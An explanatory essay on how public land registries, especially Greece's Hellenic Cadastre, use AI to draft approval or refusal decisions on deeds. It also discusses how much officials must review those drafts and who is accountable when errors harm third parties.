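# Human review and accountability for AI-drafted decisions in public land registries

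## What a land registry decides and whom a mistake harms

A land registry is a public office that keeps the official record of rights in land, such as who owns a plot, which bank has a mortgage over it, and which neighbour may cross it to reach the road. When people sell, inherit, give away or mortgage land, they send the registry the document that changes those rights, and an official decides whether to alter the record. Some registries, including the Hellenic Cadastre in Greece, now use artificial intelligence for part of this work. Software reads the document, applies legal rules to it and drafts an approval or a refusal, which the official then signs.

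### What the register records

Land records have two parts, which many countries built separately. A cadastre is an inventory of parcels. The *Statement on the Cadastre* (1995) from the International Federation of Surveyors (FIG) describes it as an up-to-date, parcel-based information system that records interests in land, usually with a geometric description of each parcel. Every parcel has its own code, and a cadastral map shows where the parcels lie. A land register is the official record of legal rights such as ownership, leases and mortgages. In continental Europe, surveyors traditionally kept the maps while courts and lawyers handled the rights, but some countries have since merged the two jobs in one organisation. A body with "cadastre" in its name may therefore deal with many questions of property law.

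People submit registrable deeds to the registry for entry in the register. These are documents that change rights in land, such as a sale, gift, inheritance acceptance or mortgage. The effect of the entry depends on the country. Under deeds registration, the registry files the document, and the entry is evidence only that a transaction took place. If the seller never owned the land, filing the deed does not help the buyer, so a careful buyer has a lawyer trace the seller's ownership back through earlier deeds. Under title registration, the registry enters the right itself, and the entry confers or guarantees that right, so the buyer can mostly rely on the register.

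England and Wales have a strong form of title registration. Under section 58 of the Land Registration Act 2002, if a person is entered in the register as proprietor of a legal estate (the formal ownership of land) that would not otherwise be theirs, the law treats it as theirs "as a result of the registration". The *Land Registration Act 2002 Explanatory Notes* give the example of a forged transfer, where the person the registrar enters because of the forgery still gets the legal estate. According to the RICS Land Journal, a magazine for surveyors, the person on the register is the legal owner even if the chain of earlier deeds points to someone else.

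*What would title registration bring to a deeds system* (Zevenbergen and Ploeger, 2019) places real systems on a sliding scale rather than in two categories. In Germany, an entry stands until someone proves it wrong, while Australia guarantees entries in full. In France and the Netherlands, a sale must be registered to bind third parties, or even to take effect at all, but registration does not prove that the sale was valid. The Dutch registrar may not block a deed merely because the cadastre shows someone other than the seller as owner. Instead, the registrar enters the buyer's name with a warning and tells the notaries and the parties about the mismatch. India also registers deeds, and computerisation has not changed that. Legal 500's *Digital Land Records And The Draft Registration Bill, 2025* (2026) reports that India had computerised 99.8% of its records of rights by January 2026, but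 that these records still do not guarantee ownership.

Checks before registration matter more when an entry has a stronger legal effect. If an official in England accepts a forged deed for a house, legal ownership of the house changes, whereas in a pure deeds system the forged deed remains worthless even after it is filed.

### From signed deed to entry

In an ordinary English house sale, the seller signs a transfer deed, and the buyer's conveyancer (the lawyer or licensed specialist who handles the purchase) sends it to HM Land Registry with an application form, the fee and supporting evidence. Under *The Land Registration Rules 2003*, the application counts as made when the registry notes it in its day list, or at a set deadline if the registry has not noted it by then. The deadline is midnight at the end of the day the application arrived, or at the end of the next business day if it arrived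 at noon or later. Once the registry completes the application, the entry takes effect from the time the application counts as made, however long the checking took.

Other registries work on the same principle. In Ireland, Tailte Éireann's *Rule 58* ranks applications in the order the registration authority receives them. In Scotland, the date of a successful application becomes the date of registration, according to Registers of Scotland's *Date, Time and Order of Registration*. Registries need a way to rank rival claims because a seller can, dishonestly or by mistake, sell the same land twice or mortgage it after selling it.

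The deciding official then checks legality. This is the person whom the law empowers to accept or refuse an entry: the registrar in England and Wales, the head of a cadastral office in Greece. If something is missing or unclear, the English registrar can also send a requisition, which is a formal request for information or correction. The rules require at least 20 working days for the reply. According to HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 50*, most applicants get 60, with a warning after 40, and the registry will normally add another 20 for someone who explains the delay and is plainly working on the problem. If no full reply comes, the registry may cancel the application. The registrar may also reject a substantially defective application on arrival, though lesser faults now lead to a requisition instead, according to HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 49*. While an application is pending,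 a third party who knows about it can object in a signed statement that gives grounds.

One application often bundles several transactions, such as the end of the seller's mortgage, the transfer of the house and the buyer's new mortgage. If only the new mortgage has a fault that cannot be fixed, HM Land Registry cancels that part and completes the rest. If the transfer has such a fault, the new mortgage cannot go ahead either. After a cancellation, the applicant can apply again, but the new application has a later filing time, and someone else may have applied in between.

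### Fixed rules and legal judgement

Much of the checking is routine. HM Land Registry's *Tackling avoidable requisitions* (2025) lists the 32 most common requests, known as requisitions, that a more careful applicant would have prevented. They concern problems such as names in the deed that do not match the register, missing pages, a missing witness address, an insufficient fee or a missing tax certificate. HM Land Registry's main page about requisitions puts the avoidable ones at nearly half of the total. *Avoidable and unavoidable requisitions*, also from HM Land Registry, defines a requisition as avoidable if the forms, the rules, the published guidance or the register itself already made the requirement clear. Because these requirements are already written down, a conventional computer program has most of what it needs to check them. Avoidable requisitions are not exactly the ones a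 program could catch, however, because HM Land Registry defined them by what a conveyancer could have foreseen, not by what a machine can test.

Even the simplest checks sometimes require judgment. Anyone can see whether the tax certificate is there, but *Practice guide 50* also lists transactions that need no certificate. These include a transfer in which no beneficial interest passes (the right to enjoy the property or its proceeds stays with whoever held it) and most purchases under £40,000, counting any linked transaction. Deciding whether two purchases are linked may require reading the documents and knowing some law. Similarly, software can easily spot that the deed has "Catherine" and the register "Katherine", but deciding whether they are the same woman requires evidence.

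A harder case is the power of attorney, a document by which one person, the donor, authorises another, the attorney, to sign on the donor's behalf. HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 9* lists four points to establish: that the donor validly executed the power as a deed, that it was still in force at the date of the transaction, that it authorised the particular action, and, where necessary, that it was made under the correct statute.

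Suppose a son sells his mother's house to a cousin for half its value. He acts under a lasting power of attorney, a type that can remain valid after the donor loses mental capacity.

- An attorney may use a lasting power only after the Office of the Public Guardian has registered it. A clerk or a program can look that up.
- The mother may have written that her son can act only once she has lost capacity. The registry then wants written confirmation from a doctor or mental health specialist, but first someone has to find that sentence in the document and see what it means.
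- A lasting power gives very limited authority to make gifts, and a gift beyond those limits is void unless the Court of Protection has approved it. Is a sale at half price partly a gift?

The registry cannot settle the last point from any box on the form. Enduring powers of attorney are an older type that donors can no longer create. When an attorney uses one to sell at an apparent undervalue, HM Land Registry treats the sale as involving a gift or benefit and will usually refuse to register it without court authority. Somebody still has to notice that the price looks low and decide what to compare it with.

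The law also protects buyers from some defects. If a sale took place within 12 months of a power of attorney coming into operation, the buyer may assume that nobody has revoked it. An official who finds a possible flaw therefore has to ask whether it matters to this buyer. Better identity checks are not enough on their own either. As Legal 500 observes of India's plans for digital authentication, proving who signed does not prove that the signer owned the land or held a valid power of attorney.

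### Who bears the loss

A wrong refusal occurs when the registry refuses or delays an entry even though the application met the legal conditions. It harms the applicant, sometimes badly, since a buyer may lose priority or be unable to sell on. But the applicant finds out, because the registry sends a requisition stating what it requires. A conveyancer who has the file can then answer the requisition, dispute it or ask for more time.

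A wrong approval is an entry that the registry makes although the application did not meet the legal conditions. The applicant gets the desired result and has no reason to complain. The loss usually falls on someone who took no part in the application, such as a former owner whose signature a fraudster forged, a co-owner whose consent nobody obtained, a neighbour who loses a strip of garden, or a creditor whose security is removed from the register. These people can object only if they hear of the application. HM Land Registry warns that anyone whose address in the register is out of date may miss important notices and suffer loss as a result. In the Netherlands, according to Zevenbergen and Ploeger, the registry notifies the parties involved when it changes a cadastral entry, and they can object and appeal. Notification helps people the registry knows about but does little for others, such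 as an heir whose inheritance was never registered.

Such a mistake can go unnoticed for a long time. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea reported in April 2026 that owners notice errors in the cadastre when they want to sell or need a building permit, and that a true owner who leaves an error uncorrected can lose the property. Its examples are errors of survey and first registration, so they are not direct evidence about deeds that an official wrongly accepted. But those mistakes probably also go unnoticed, because few people look up the entry for land they already believe is theirs.

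By the time the owner discovers the fraud, the land may have changed hands again. Title registration exists so that later buyers can rely on the register, and the law generally protects those who bought in good faith, often on condition that they paid. The former owner then faces an innocent buyer rather than the fraudster. Legal systems respond with rectification (changing an entry to correct a mistake, sometimes against the interest of the person now registered) and indemnity (compensation from the registry or the state for loss caused by a mistake in the register), but someone may still end up with money instead of a home. The applicant can lose too. In *Swift 1st Ltd v The Chief Land Registrar*, Lord Justice Patten (2015) dealt with a lender that sought indemnity after its registered mortgage turned out to be forged. The property's rightful owner was in occupation.

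A reasonable argument against spending more effort on approvals is that nearly all of them are fine. Zevenbergen and Ploeger remark that extra work on every transfer is hard to justify to clients or parliaments when it would reduce problems in probably fewer than one case in a thousand. That figure is a rough estimate from a country where notaries check the seller's title before the deed reaches the registry, so a registry without that check should not rely on it.

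A registry will also struggle to find its own wrong approvals. HM Land Registry can list its 32 most common avoidable requisitions because it sent them. It can't use the same records to list the deeds that staff should have queried but didn't, since those look like every other completed application. A registry that relies on complaints to find mistakes will mostly find wrong refusals. Approvals therefore need at least as much care as refusals, even though almost nobody will ask for it.

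### Rule-based programs and language models

Registries can use two kinds of software for this work. A rule-based program follows instructions that a person wrote in advance, such as sending a requisition if the fee paid is lower than the fee due. It always gives the same answer for the same data, and a programmer can trace a wrong answer to a faulty rule or input. A bad rule can do a lot of damage because the program applies it to every case, but the damage follows a pattern that testers can find. The main limitation is that the program needs its facts in fixed fields. A power of attorney may allow the sale of "any of my property other than the family home" in the middle of a long paragraph, and the program cannot interpret that wording.

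A language model is a program that uses statistical patterns learned from a very large quantity of text to produce new text piece by piece. It can take a whole power of attorney, however it is worded, and produce a summary of what the attorney may do or a complete decision with reasons. It can therefore handle the part of the job that fixed rules cannot. But its errors are harder to predict, because nobody wrote out rules for its answers that a person could check for mistakes. A model might handle forty powers of attorney correctly and then miss the exception for the family home in the next because it was phrased unusually. It might also cite a clause that the deed does not contain. Faulty text usually reads as smoothly as correct text, so readers cannot rely on the style to spot errors.

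The software drafts a decision, which is a proposed approval or refusal that has no legal effect until the deciding official adopts it. If a misread clause in a deed leads to a drafted refusal and the official signs it, the applicant has the deed and good reason to check the decision against it. If the same misreading leads to a drafted approval, the applicant is satisfied, and the official may be the last person to read the deed for years.

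## Deciding what the software may draft and what it may settle alone

Before a registry buys or builds such software, it has to decide how much the software may do without a person. One answer for the whole office will not do, because checking a fee and interpreting a power of attorney are such different jobs. The registry has to answer separately for each step of the work and each type of deed. It can choose from four levels:

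1. A check before filing: software tests an application before the registry accepts it, and the applicant corrects whatever fails the test.
2. Extraction of data: software copies names, dates, prices and parcel codes from the documents into fixed fields, but proposes no outcome.
3. A drafted decision: software proposes an approval or a refusal, and the deciding official adopts or changes it.
4. A fully automated decision: the approval or refusal takes legal effect without a person examining the individual case.

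The level depends on how much authority the registry gives the software, regardless of the technology. A rule-based program can settle a case alone, while a language model might just fill in a form. Landowners can therefore learn little about their risk from an announcement that a registry uses AI. One application can also pass through several levels. Software might check the title number before the buyer's conveyancer files the application, then copy the price from the deed, and leave the decision on the transfer to an official.

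### The Greek tool

Greece works at the third level. Its Hellenic Cadastre has replaced 392 local mortgage offices, which left behind handwritten books and thousands of unprocessed deeds, according to the Greek Ministry of Digital Governance's slides *Η Ελλάδα αποκτά επιτέλους Εθνικό Κτηματολόγιο μετά από δεκαετίες αναμονής* (2026). Protothema's October 2024 *Land Registry* article describes how, to approve a deed, the head of a cadastral office had to read a contract of up to 200 pages, find the facts the law requires and check each condition by hand.

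The Cadastre began using its AI tool in September 2024. The ministry built it on Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft cloud service for using OpenAI's language models, and Microsoft helped develop and host it. AMNA's *Land registry*, a report by the Greek state news agency on the official launch, lists what the tool does. It first reads the contract and recognises the type of act, such as a sale. It then identifies the elements legally required for that type and checks whether they are all present, including notifications and the statement for ENFIA, the Greek annual property tax. Finally, it recommends that the head of the office approve or reject.

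The draft also highlights the points in the contract that need attention, according to the OECD's *Law 5142/2024 Completion of land registration, simplification of procedures* (2025), an entry in an international database of AI policies. A missing document need not lead to a refusal, since Greek law gives applicants five days to correct formal omissions. The head of the office still makes the final decision. Dimitris Papastergiou, the minister of digital governance, said at the launch that AI would not make decisions but would help the officials who do.

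Accounts of the tool differ on how much it checks. Kathimerini's *AI app enlisted to review contracts for land registry* reported that the tool would verify that all the information in a contract is accurate. AMNA and the OECD describe only a check that the contract is complete. A complete file can still be wrong, because the tax statement may belong to another flat or the seller's marriage certificate may show that a spouse owns half. If officials believe that the tool has verified the facts when it has only found the documents, they will skip checks that nobody else is doing.

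The OECD's *Cadastre* (2025) describes a system that categorises contracts, applies the relevant legal rules and generates assessments, but it is unclear which part of the system applies the rules. The language model might do all of this itself, or it might only extract the facts and pass them to a conventional program that applies the rules. A registry with a choice should prefer the second design, because testers can check the rules once and then focus on whether the model read the documents correctly. With the first design, a wrong draft could come from a misread clause or a misapplied rule, and testers would struggle to tell which.

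Even the first step, recognising the type of act, affects every later step. If the tool mistakes a gift for a sale, it will look for the documents a sale requires, and it may find all of them.

### What the output figures show

Protothema's *Land Registry* article of June 2025 reports that officials had issued 118,000 decisions with the tool's support by that month. Protothema's *Ελληνικό Κτηματολόγιο* (2026) gives 310,000 completed deeds by April 2026, a figure the ministry's slides repeated in June 2026. If the two counts measure the same thing, use rose from roughly 13,000 deeds a month to 19,000.

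The 310,000 deeds completed with AI are a large number for a tool that began as a pilot, but they are still a minority of the Cadastre's work. The Cadastre completed 650,000 deeds in 2025 and 247,000 in the first three months of 2026. Even if all the deeds completed with AI fell within those fifteen months, they would make up only about a third of the total. The published figures do not break the 310,000 down by type of deed, so an outsider can't tell whether officials use the tool mainly for simple sales or also for inheritances and powers of attorney.

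It is harder to establish how much the tool has sped up the work. Protothema and the ministry both give 650,000 deeds for 2025, but for 2024 Protothema gives 251,000 and the ministry's slides show 434,000. Output therefore either rose by half or more than doubled, depending on which 2024 figure is right. The last mortgage offices also joined the Cadastre at the start of 2025, which changed the workload and the number of staff. According to the Greek Ministry of Digital Governance's *Απάντηση στην υπ’ αρ. 50/7.10.2025 Ερώτηση του βουλευτή κ. Γ. Νικητιάδη*, the Cadastre signed agreements with 13 bar associations in March 2025 for outside lawyers to assist with legal review. The tool probably contributed to the increase, but we cannot separate its effect from that of the lawyers using these totals.

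The best-known claim, reported by AMNA, is that a process that cost 15 euros could cost as little as 30 cents. But AMNA also reports that the tool cut processing time to less than half, or even a third, in tests. A third of 15 euros is 5 euros, so if the official's time makes up most of the original cost, the 30 cents cannot include the time the official still spends on the draft. It may be the price of the computing. The OECD database has the same figure, but a national contact point submitted that entry, so it does not independently confirm the figure. A registry that budgeted 30 cents for each deed would leave almost nothing for human review.

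There is even less evidence about the tool's accuracy. Stelios Sakaretsios, the president of the Cadastre, told Protothema that it is comparable to the accuracy of a full manual review and in many cases superior, but he gave no number of test cases, error rate or definition of an error. No independent test appears to be public. The number of completed deeds can't substitute for such a test, because a wrong approval may go unnoticed for years.

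The closest thing to an outside assessment is the Greek Court of Audit's report 5/2025, which examined the whole cadastre project. PASOK's *Πρόωρη περαίωση, μεταφορά εκκρεμοτήτων, στρεβλώσεις ανταγωνισμού και σοβαροί κίνδυνοι* (2026), a parliamentary question by members of an opposition party, summarises its findings. According to this summary, AI seems to have sped up the processing of deeds significantly, but the court stressed the need for safeguards, checks, training and continued human judgement. The call for training is in tension with Protothema's report at the launch that the tool's main strength was that staff needed no training to use it. In June 2026 the PASOK members asked the ministry what it does to prevent over-reliance on the tool and to check its accuracy periodically. They also asked for a technical description and any data-protection impact assessment.

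Greece has shown that a national registry can put AI-drafted decisions into daily use within two years, but it is not yet clear whether the drafts are good enough.

### Where other registries draw the line

In England and Wales, HM Land Registry announced in February 2025 that from that autumn customers would be unable to submit digital applications containing simple errors, such as a wrong name or title number (*Enhanced registration service to reduce requisitions and delays*). The software highlights the error, and the customer fixes it and resubmits. HM Land Registry estimated that this could save customers 300,000 hours a year by 2028, about the working time of 150 people. It planned further checks on the data in transfer and mortgage deeds for late 2026. The checks use fixed rules, and the announcement does not mention AI.

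Such checks can harm applicants even though they never change the register, because an application that the software blocks has no place in the queue. If the conveyancer needs two days to deal with a misspelt name, a rival buyer or a creditor of the seller may file in the meantime. A registry can avoid most of this harm by letting the applicant file anyway with an explanation, which a caseworker then reads. It should block an application only if no official could process it, for instance because the title number does not exist.

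In 17 Indian States, according to Legal 500, registering a deed automatically sends another office an electronic request for mutation, which is a change to the government's land revenue records. The software needs only a simple rule to do this, and it isn't drafting a decision, because it opens a case without proposing how to settle it. The stakes are also lower than for a change to title, because India's Supreme Court has held that mutation entries neither create nor extinguish title and serve only fiscal purposes. A mistaken request could still put the wrong person in the tax records, but it would not transfer the land.

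Gulf News' *Dubai’s new platform uses AI to automate registrations* describes a platform on which property developers register projects and sales. AI reads identity cards, passports and sales contracts and fills in the application. The Dubai Land Department may approve a transaction on submission if it meets the department's business rules, so the AI does not decide the approval.

This is a sensible division of labour, but the fixed rules only protect the buyer if the data going into them is right. Suppose a contract is for flat 1406 and the AI enters flat 1408. If the developer has not yet sold either flat, the wrong entry may satisfy every rule. The developer can assign separate staff to submit and to review transactions, which may catch the error, but those people work for the seller. A safer design would compare every field the AI fills in with a second source, such as the developer's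 own list of sales, and send any mismatch to an official.

Developers' sales are probably among the better candidates for automatic approval. The department already has records of the project and its units, and the platform covers escrow accounts, in which a bank holds money for the project. A private sale of a family house comes with far less information. The Gulf News report does not list the business rules, so Dubai's example can't show which transactions are safe to approve automatically.

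Greece has considered a similar step. In June 2025 Protothema reported that the Cadastre was close to an agreement with notaries on a digital summary to accompany each deed. Software would use government databases to fill in fixed fields for the parcel code, the parties, the price and the description of the property. If everything matched the official registers, an algorithm would approve the transaction and issue the certificate within minutes. The decision would then be fully automated, whereas heads of office now sign the drafts. It would also need less AI than the current tool, because the software would not have to extract the facts from 200 pages of prose.

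Judging by public descriptions, none of these registries lets a language model settle a case by its own reading of a deed. Approval that is automatic, or may become so, depends on rules applied to structured data. That could change, because the United Arab Emirates aims to run half of its government sectors, services and operations through autonomous AI within two years, and Greece has a backlog that makes faster methods attractive. About 120,000 registrable deeds were waiting there in 2026, according to Protothema's *Κτηματολόγιο* (2026), and the Cadastre's general director expected the number of cases to rise.

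### Choosing a level for each case

A registry can choose a level of automation for a case by considering how easily it could reverse a wrong entry, how much judgement the case needs, how attractive the case is to fraudsters, and who could lose without being a party to the application.

A wrong entry is easiest to reverse before the new owner sells the land or borrows against it, and automation can leave the registry less time to reverse it. If the certificate arrives within minutes, the new owner can resell the land the same day, before a notice has reached the former owner. A registry can approve an entry automatically and still hold back the certificate for a few days.

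The need for judgement is easy to overlook when a decision depends on facts outside the file. Legal 500 notes that many Indian States restrict purchases of agricultural land by non-farmers, or sales of tribal land, and that neither the land-record portals nor the registration system checks for these restrictions. If such a sale has every document on its list, a program could approve it even though State law forbids it.

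Fraud needs separate attention because a forged file may be very easy to process. A competent fraudster supplies every document with matching names, so the file passes a completeness check more smoothly than one from an honest but careless seller. Fixed rules are also predictable, so a fraudster who learns which cases the software approves automatically can prepare one that fits. But human review creates opportunities for corruption. Protothema reports that some Greek land registry employees demanded money from citizens for faster processing and that cases have gone to court. Processing simple cases automatically would remove that temptation.

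The last consideration is often the most important, since people who are not party to the application have no chance to correct the software. Κρανίδης (2026), in *Κτηματολόγιο*, gives an example from Greek boundary corrections. An owner's deed describes a plot of 600 square metres, but the Cadastre shows 560. If the extra 40 square metres would come from the neighbour's land, the neighbour has to take part in the procedure, even though changing the number looks like clerical work.

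Whether software may settle a change alone can depend on whether the affected owners consent. According to Protothema's October 2024 article, Greek owners can correct the floor area of a flat without the other owners' signatures, provided that the change does not affect adjacent properties. The article also describes a digital process in which boundary changes go through automatically if the neighbours agree. The software's task is then much simpler, because it has to confirm that the right neighbours agreed, and nobody has to decide who is right about the boundary.

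A serious problem on any one of these counts should be enough to keep a case with a person, even if the others raise no concern. A forged sale, for example, may need little legal judgement and still cost someone a home. One could object that almost every deed has some serious problem if examined closely enough, and that sending them all to officials would keep thousands of honest applicants waiting. Registries can avoid this by defining narrow types of case. "Mortgages" is too broad, but "release of a mortgage that the lender itself requests through its secure account" may be safe enough to automate.

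The table applies this approach to five deeds in a registry with strong title registration. The ratings are starting points, which a registry should adjust to its own law and test results. It could be less strict where an entry does not confer ownership.

| Deed | Reversing a wrong entry | Judgement needed | Fraud risk | Who else could lose | Highest suitable level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a mortgage, requested by the lender | Possible until the owner sells or borrows again | Low | Low if the lender uses a secure account | Hardly anyone, as the lender bears the main loss | Fully automated decision |
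| New mortgage, signed by the owner | Hard once the lender has paid out | Low to medium | High | An owner whose signature is forged, or a co-owner | Drafted decision |
| Sale of a whole parcel, signed by the owner | Hard after a resale or new mortgage | Low to medium | High | The true owner, a co-owner or a creditor | Drafted decision |
| Acceptance of an inheritance | Possible until the heirs sell | High | Medium | A missing heir or a creditor of the estate | Extraction of data |
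| Sale by an agent under a power of attorney | Hard after a resale or new mortgage | High | High | The owner, who may be far away | Drafted decision, with an official reading the whole power |

Both deeds in the last two rows need a lot of judgement, but only the agent's sale gets a draft, because its decisive fact is likely to be in the documents. The power of attorney normally states the limits of the agent's authority, so a draft can quote the relevant clause and the official can check it. In an inheritance, the worst problem may be a daughter whom none of the documents mention. A draft that recommends approval because the papers agree with each other would make the official more confident without providing any new evidence.

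A mortgage release qualifies for the top level, where the software settles cases alone, only because the bank requesting it is also the party that would lose by it. If the borrower submits the release instead, with a letter that seems to come from the bank, an official needs to handle the case. The program that sorts the cases should therefore identify the submitter from the login rather than from a language model's reading of the letter. Otherwise, a misreading could let a forged release through without human review.

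A sorting program should also be cautious with cases that fit no category. If a case fails any rule for automatic approval, the program should send it to an official and mark the failed rule. Automatic refusal would save little extra time and would wrongly reject cases that failed only because of a mistake in the rules.

### A sale outside the agent's authority

A complete file can still contain a fatal defect, as in this invented case. Anna owns an olive grove by the river and a plot with a small house by the road, both outside a village. Before she moved abroad years ago, she signed a power of attorney that allows her cousin Petros to sell "my olive grove by the river". Neither plot had a parcel code then, so the document describes the land only in words.

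Petros now signs a deed that sells the plot by the road to Maria for 120,000 euros. The deed gives the correct parcel code for that plot and states that Petros is acting for Anna under the attached power of attorney. Maria pays the full price, not knowing that the power covers only the olive grove. Petros may be dishonest, or he may have confused the two plots. All the papers are genuine, and they look the same either way.

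The registry uses software to draft decisions, much as Greece does. The software recognises a sale by an agent and looks for the documents such a sale requires. It finds the deed, the power of attorney, proof of identity, the tax statement and the plan. The seller's name matches the registered owner's, the power of attorney names Petros, and there is no sign that Anna has revoked it. Because every required document is attached, the software recommends approval.

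The software never compared the land described in the power of attorney with the land described in the deed, which is where the defect lies. Checks before filing would not have caught it, because the parcel code and the names are correct. Extraction would have copied that correct data into the same fields, and full automation would already have registered Maria as the owner.

The registry would be more likely to catch a mismatch if it replaced the check "power of attorney attached" with "power of attorney covers this parcel". A language model might well notice that one document describes a grove by the river and the other a house by the road. If the power contained a parcel code, even a simple program could compare it with the code in the deed. But Anna could easily have written "the land I inherited from my father". Neither the power nor the deed would then show which plot she meant, and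 someone would have to look up how she acquired each one.

The software's draft now goes to the head of the cadastral office. Petros had no authority to sell the plot by the road, so the head should refuse the entry unless Anna approves the sale. The draft recommends making the entry, and Anna does not know that anyone has applied for it.

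## Establishing who decides and who answers for the decision

If the head of the cadastral office signs the draft in Anna's case without opening the power of attorney, Maria becomes the registered owner of the plot by the road. When Anna finds out, she will want to know whose decision this was, because she needs a decision to challenge and someone to answer for it. The software proposed the approval and the head signed it, but someone else had chosen the software's checks long before.

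### What makes a decision an official's own

Courts in many countries ask whether the official had the power to decide and whether the official actually considered the case. A statute can grant that power directly, or someone who holds it can validly delegate it.

It is usually easy to check who has the legal power to decide. In England and Wales, section 100 of the Land Registration Act 2002 lets the registrar authorise any member of HM Land Registry to carry out the registrar's functions. An authorised caseworker can therefore complete a transfer without the Chief Land Registrar seeing it. A program is not a member of the registry, so on an ordinary reading, section 100 does not let the registrar authorise one to accept or refuse deeds. The registrar can still give caseworkers software that helps them decide.

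Whether the official considered the case is a harder question. Officials have long relied on other people's summaries, and courts accept this up to a point. In *Morgan v United States* (1936), a case about livestock market charges set by the Secretary of Agriculture, the US Supreme Court held that assistants may sift and analyse the evidence, but the person who decides must consider it.

The High Court of Australia dealt with a defective summary in *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), a case about a land grant. A mining company had told earlier ministers how the grant would affect its uranium deposit, but officials left this out of the new minister's briefing. The court held that the minister was obliged to consider this information and had failed to do so, even though he did not know about it.

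A drafted decision is also a summary that someone else prepared. If the draft omits that Anna's power covers only the olive grove, a head who relies on it has not considered whether Petros had authority to sell. On the reasoning in *Peko-Wallsend*, the approval would be flawed even if the head had read every word of the draft.

An official can also read everything and still leave the decision to someone else. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), an English court quashed the housing minister's refusal of permission to dig gravel on farmland. His policy was to refuse such applications unless the agriculture minister dropped his objection, so the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. A registry that told its staff to follow the software in every case would have the same problem.

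Signing a draft unread is most clearly unlawful when the law requires the official to judge something that only the documents can show, such as the limits of a power of attorney. The argument that it is unlawful is weaker for a routine mortgage release, where a reliable check of the lender's login may cover everything that matters. Even if a challenger proves the fault, English courts must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without it.

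### Proving that nobody read the file

Courts generally presume that officials did their job properly, so the challenger has to show otherwise. Some courts also limit the questions a challenger may ask. When the *Morgan* dispute returned to the US Supreme Court in 1941, the court held that the Secretary should not have had to testify about how he reached his decision. Later rulings allowed such questions where there was strong evidence of bad faith.

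A person challenging a decision can sometimes rely on evidence of how little time the decision-maker had to consider it. In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), the Full Court of Australia's Federal Court found that the minister had at most 43 minutes to consider two visa cancellations. It concluded that he could not have given the cases proper consideration in that time and set both decisions aside.

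Registry software could produce similar evidence by recording when an official opened a document and when the official signed. A signature ninety seconds after a 200-page contract appeared on the screen would suggest that the official had not read it all. Short times are weaker evidence in simple cases, since an experienced official may need only a minute to confirm a name and a parcel code. If the draft and the signed decision both cite a clause that the deed does not contain, the official probably did not check the deed.

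People harmed by a wrong decision may have no access to evidence that nobody read the file. Anna does not have the registry's logs and may not know that software drafted the approval. She can argue more simply that Petros had no authority to sell the plot, and an applicant who is wrongly refused can show that the deed was valid. The evidence matters more to the registry, which needs to know whether its officials are deciding cases or only signing them.

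### Who may decide in Greece

Under Greece's Law 2664/1998, which governs the working cadastre, the head of the local cadastral office decides whether to accept a registrable deed. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, considers a legality check before acceptance to be one of the cadastre's basic principles.

Other people can now decide too. Law 5142/2024, the statute that introduced the AI tool, also widened the group of people who may sign. Under article 20, as printed in the government gazette (Εφημερίδα της Κυβερνήσεως's *Νόμος υπ’ αριθμ. 5142* (2024)), the Cadastre's board may assign both the legal review and the decision to:

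- deputy heads of cadastral offices and branches,
- the head of the directorate for the cadastre's legal work,
- the Cadastre's own administrative staff with a legal specialisation,
- salaried lawyers who serve in the Cadastre, whom the 2024 law added to the list.

The board acts on a proposal from the general director. It can assign people to cases from any office in the country, so a lawyer in Athens may decide on a deed filed in Crete. The legal staff and salaried lawyers who take on this work receive an extra 200 euros a month. Anyone who challenges the decision still goes to the cadastral judge for the place where the applicant filed the deed.

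In its impact analysis of the bill, the Greek Ministry of Digital Governance said it wanted more people to have the power to decide because of the backlog, especially the cases from the mortgage offices that were closing. More signatories could improve review, since each official would have fewer deeds to read. They could also weaken it if the new signatories know little about local land and rely on the draft instead. The effect depends on how many deeds the Cadastre expects each person to finish.

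The Cadastre made similar arrangements for Rhodes, Kos and Leros, where an older land registration system from Italian rule left its own backlog. According to vimatisko.gr (2026), a regional news site, the heads of the Dodecanese office and its Kos branch decide on the pending deeds there. The board may assign this work to the Cadastre's university-educated staff. Law 5321/2026 removed the 31 December 2025 deadline on that power.

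Valid delegation matters most when outsiders join the process. Protothema reports that the Cadastre plans to invite bids before the end of 2026 for outside legal and technical support, and that groups of engineers, lawyers and consultancies may compete. Article 20 does not list such contractors, so it gives the board no power to delegate decisions to them. They may prepare a file, but an authorised person still has to consider it. A deed could pass through a language model and a contractor before it reaches the official, who might assume that at least one of them had opened the power of attorney.

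### The legal status of the Greek draft

Article 11 of Law 5142/2024 allows the Cadastre to use an AI system that prepares recommendations on whether a deed meets the conditions for registration. These recommendations do not bind the deciding body, which does not have to give reasons for departing from them. The article also requires the system to comply with the EU's AI and data-protection rules.

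The Greek legislature added the exemption from giving reasons after Parliament's Scientific Service, whose staff comment on bills before the vote, reviewed the bill in September 2024. The Service classified the AI recommendation as a simple opinion, which is advice that the deciding body may reject. Greek authorities normally have to explain why they depart from such advice, so the Service asked whether the words "does not bind in any way" meant that no explanation was necessary, and advised the legislature to state this in the text if so.

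This was probably a sensible choice. If officials had to write a justification each time they rejected a draft, but could accept one with a click, busy officials would have a good reason to accept. But the Cadastre loses information about why its software was wrong. It could recover most of this by giving officials an optional list of common faults to tick. The exemption covers only the departure from the software's advice, so officials must still explain a refusal to the applicant.

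The Scientific Service also asked how long the deciding body must wait for the recommendation before deciding without one. The final article sets no deadline. Since the tool is optional for the Cadastre, an official can presumably decide without a draft if the tool fails. The Cadastre should put this in its internal rules, because otherwise staff may treat a missing draft as a reason to delay a deed.

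Article 11 protects the official's freedom to disagree, but it doesn't test whether the official has formed a view. It treats a head who agrees with every draft after careful study the same as one who never opens a file. Its reference to the judgement of the deciding body does suggest that someone has to exercise judgement, so Anna's lawyer could argue that an unread approval falls outside the process the legislature intended. However, her argument about Petros's authority would be much easier to win.

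Article 11 also limits what Greece can automate, because it covers only recommendations to a body that then decides. The Cadastre has discussed automatic approval with notaries, but that would involve no such body, so the legislature would have to pass another provision to authorize it.

### What Greek public bodies owe the public

Greece also has general rules for AI in public bodies, which Law 4961/2022 introduced before the EU adopted its AI regulation. Homo Digitalis (2025), a Greek digital-rights organisation, still treated article 4 of that law as an additional rule alongside the EU regulation.

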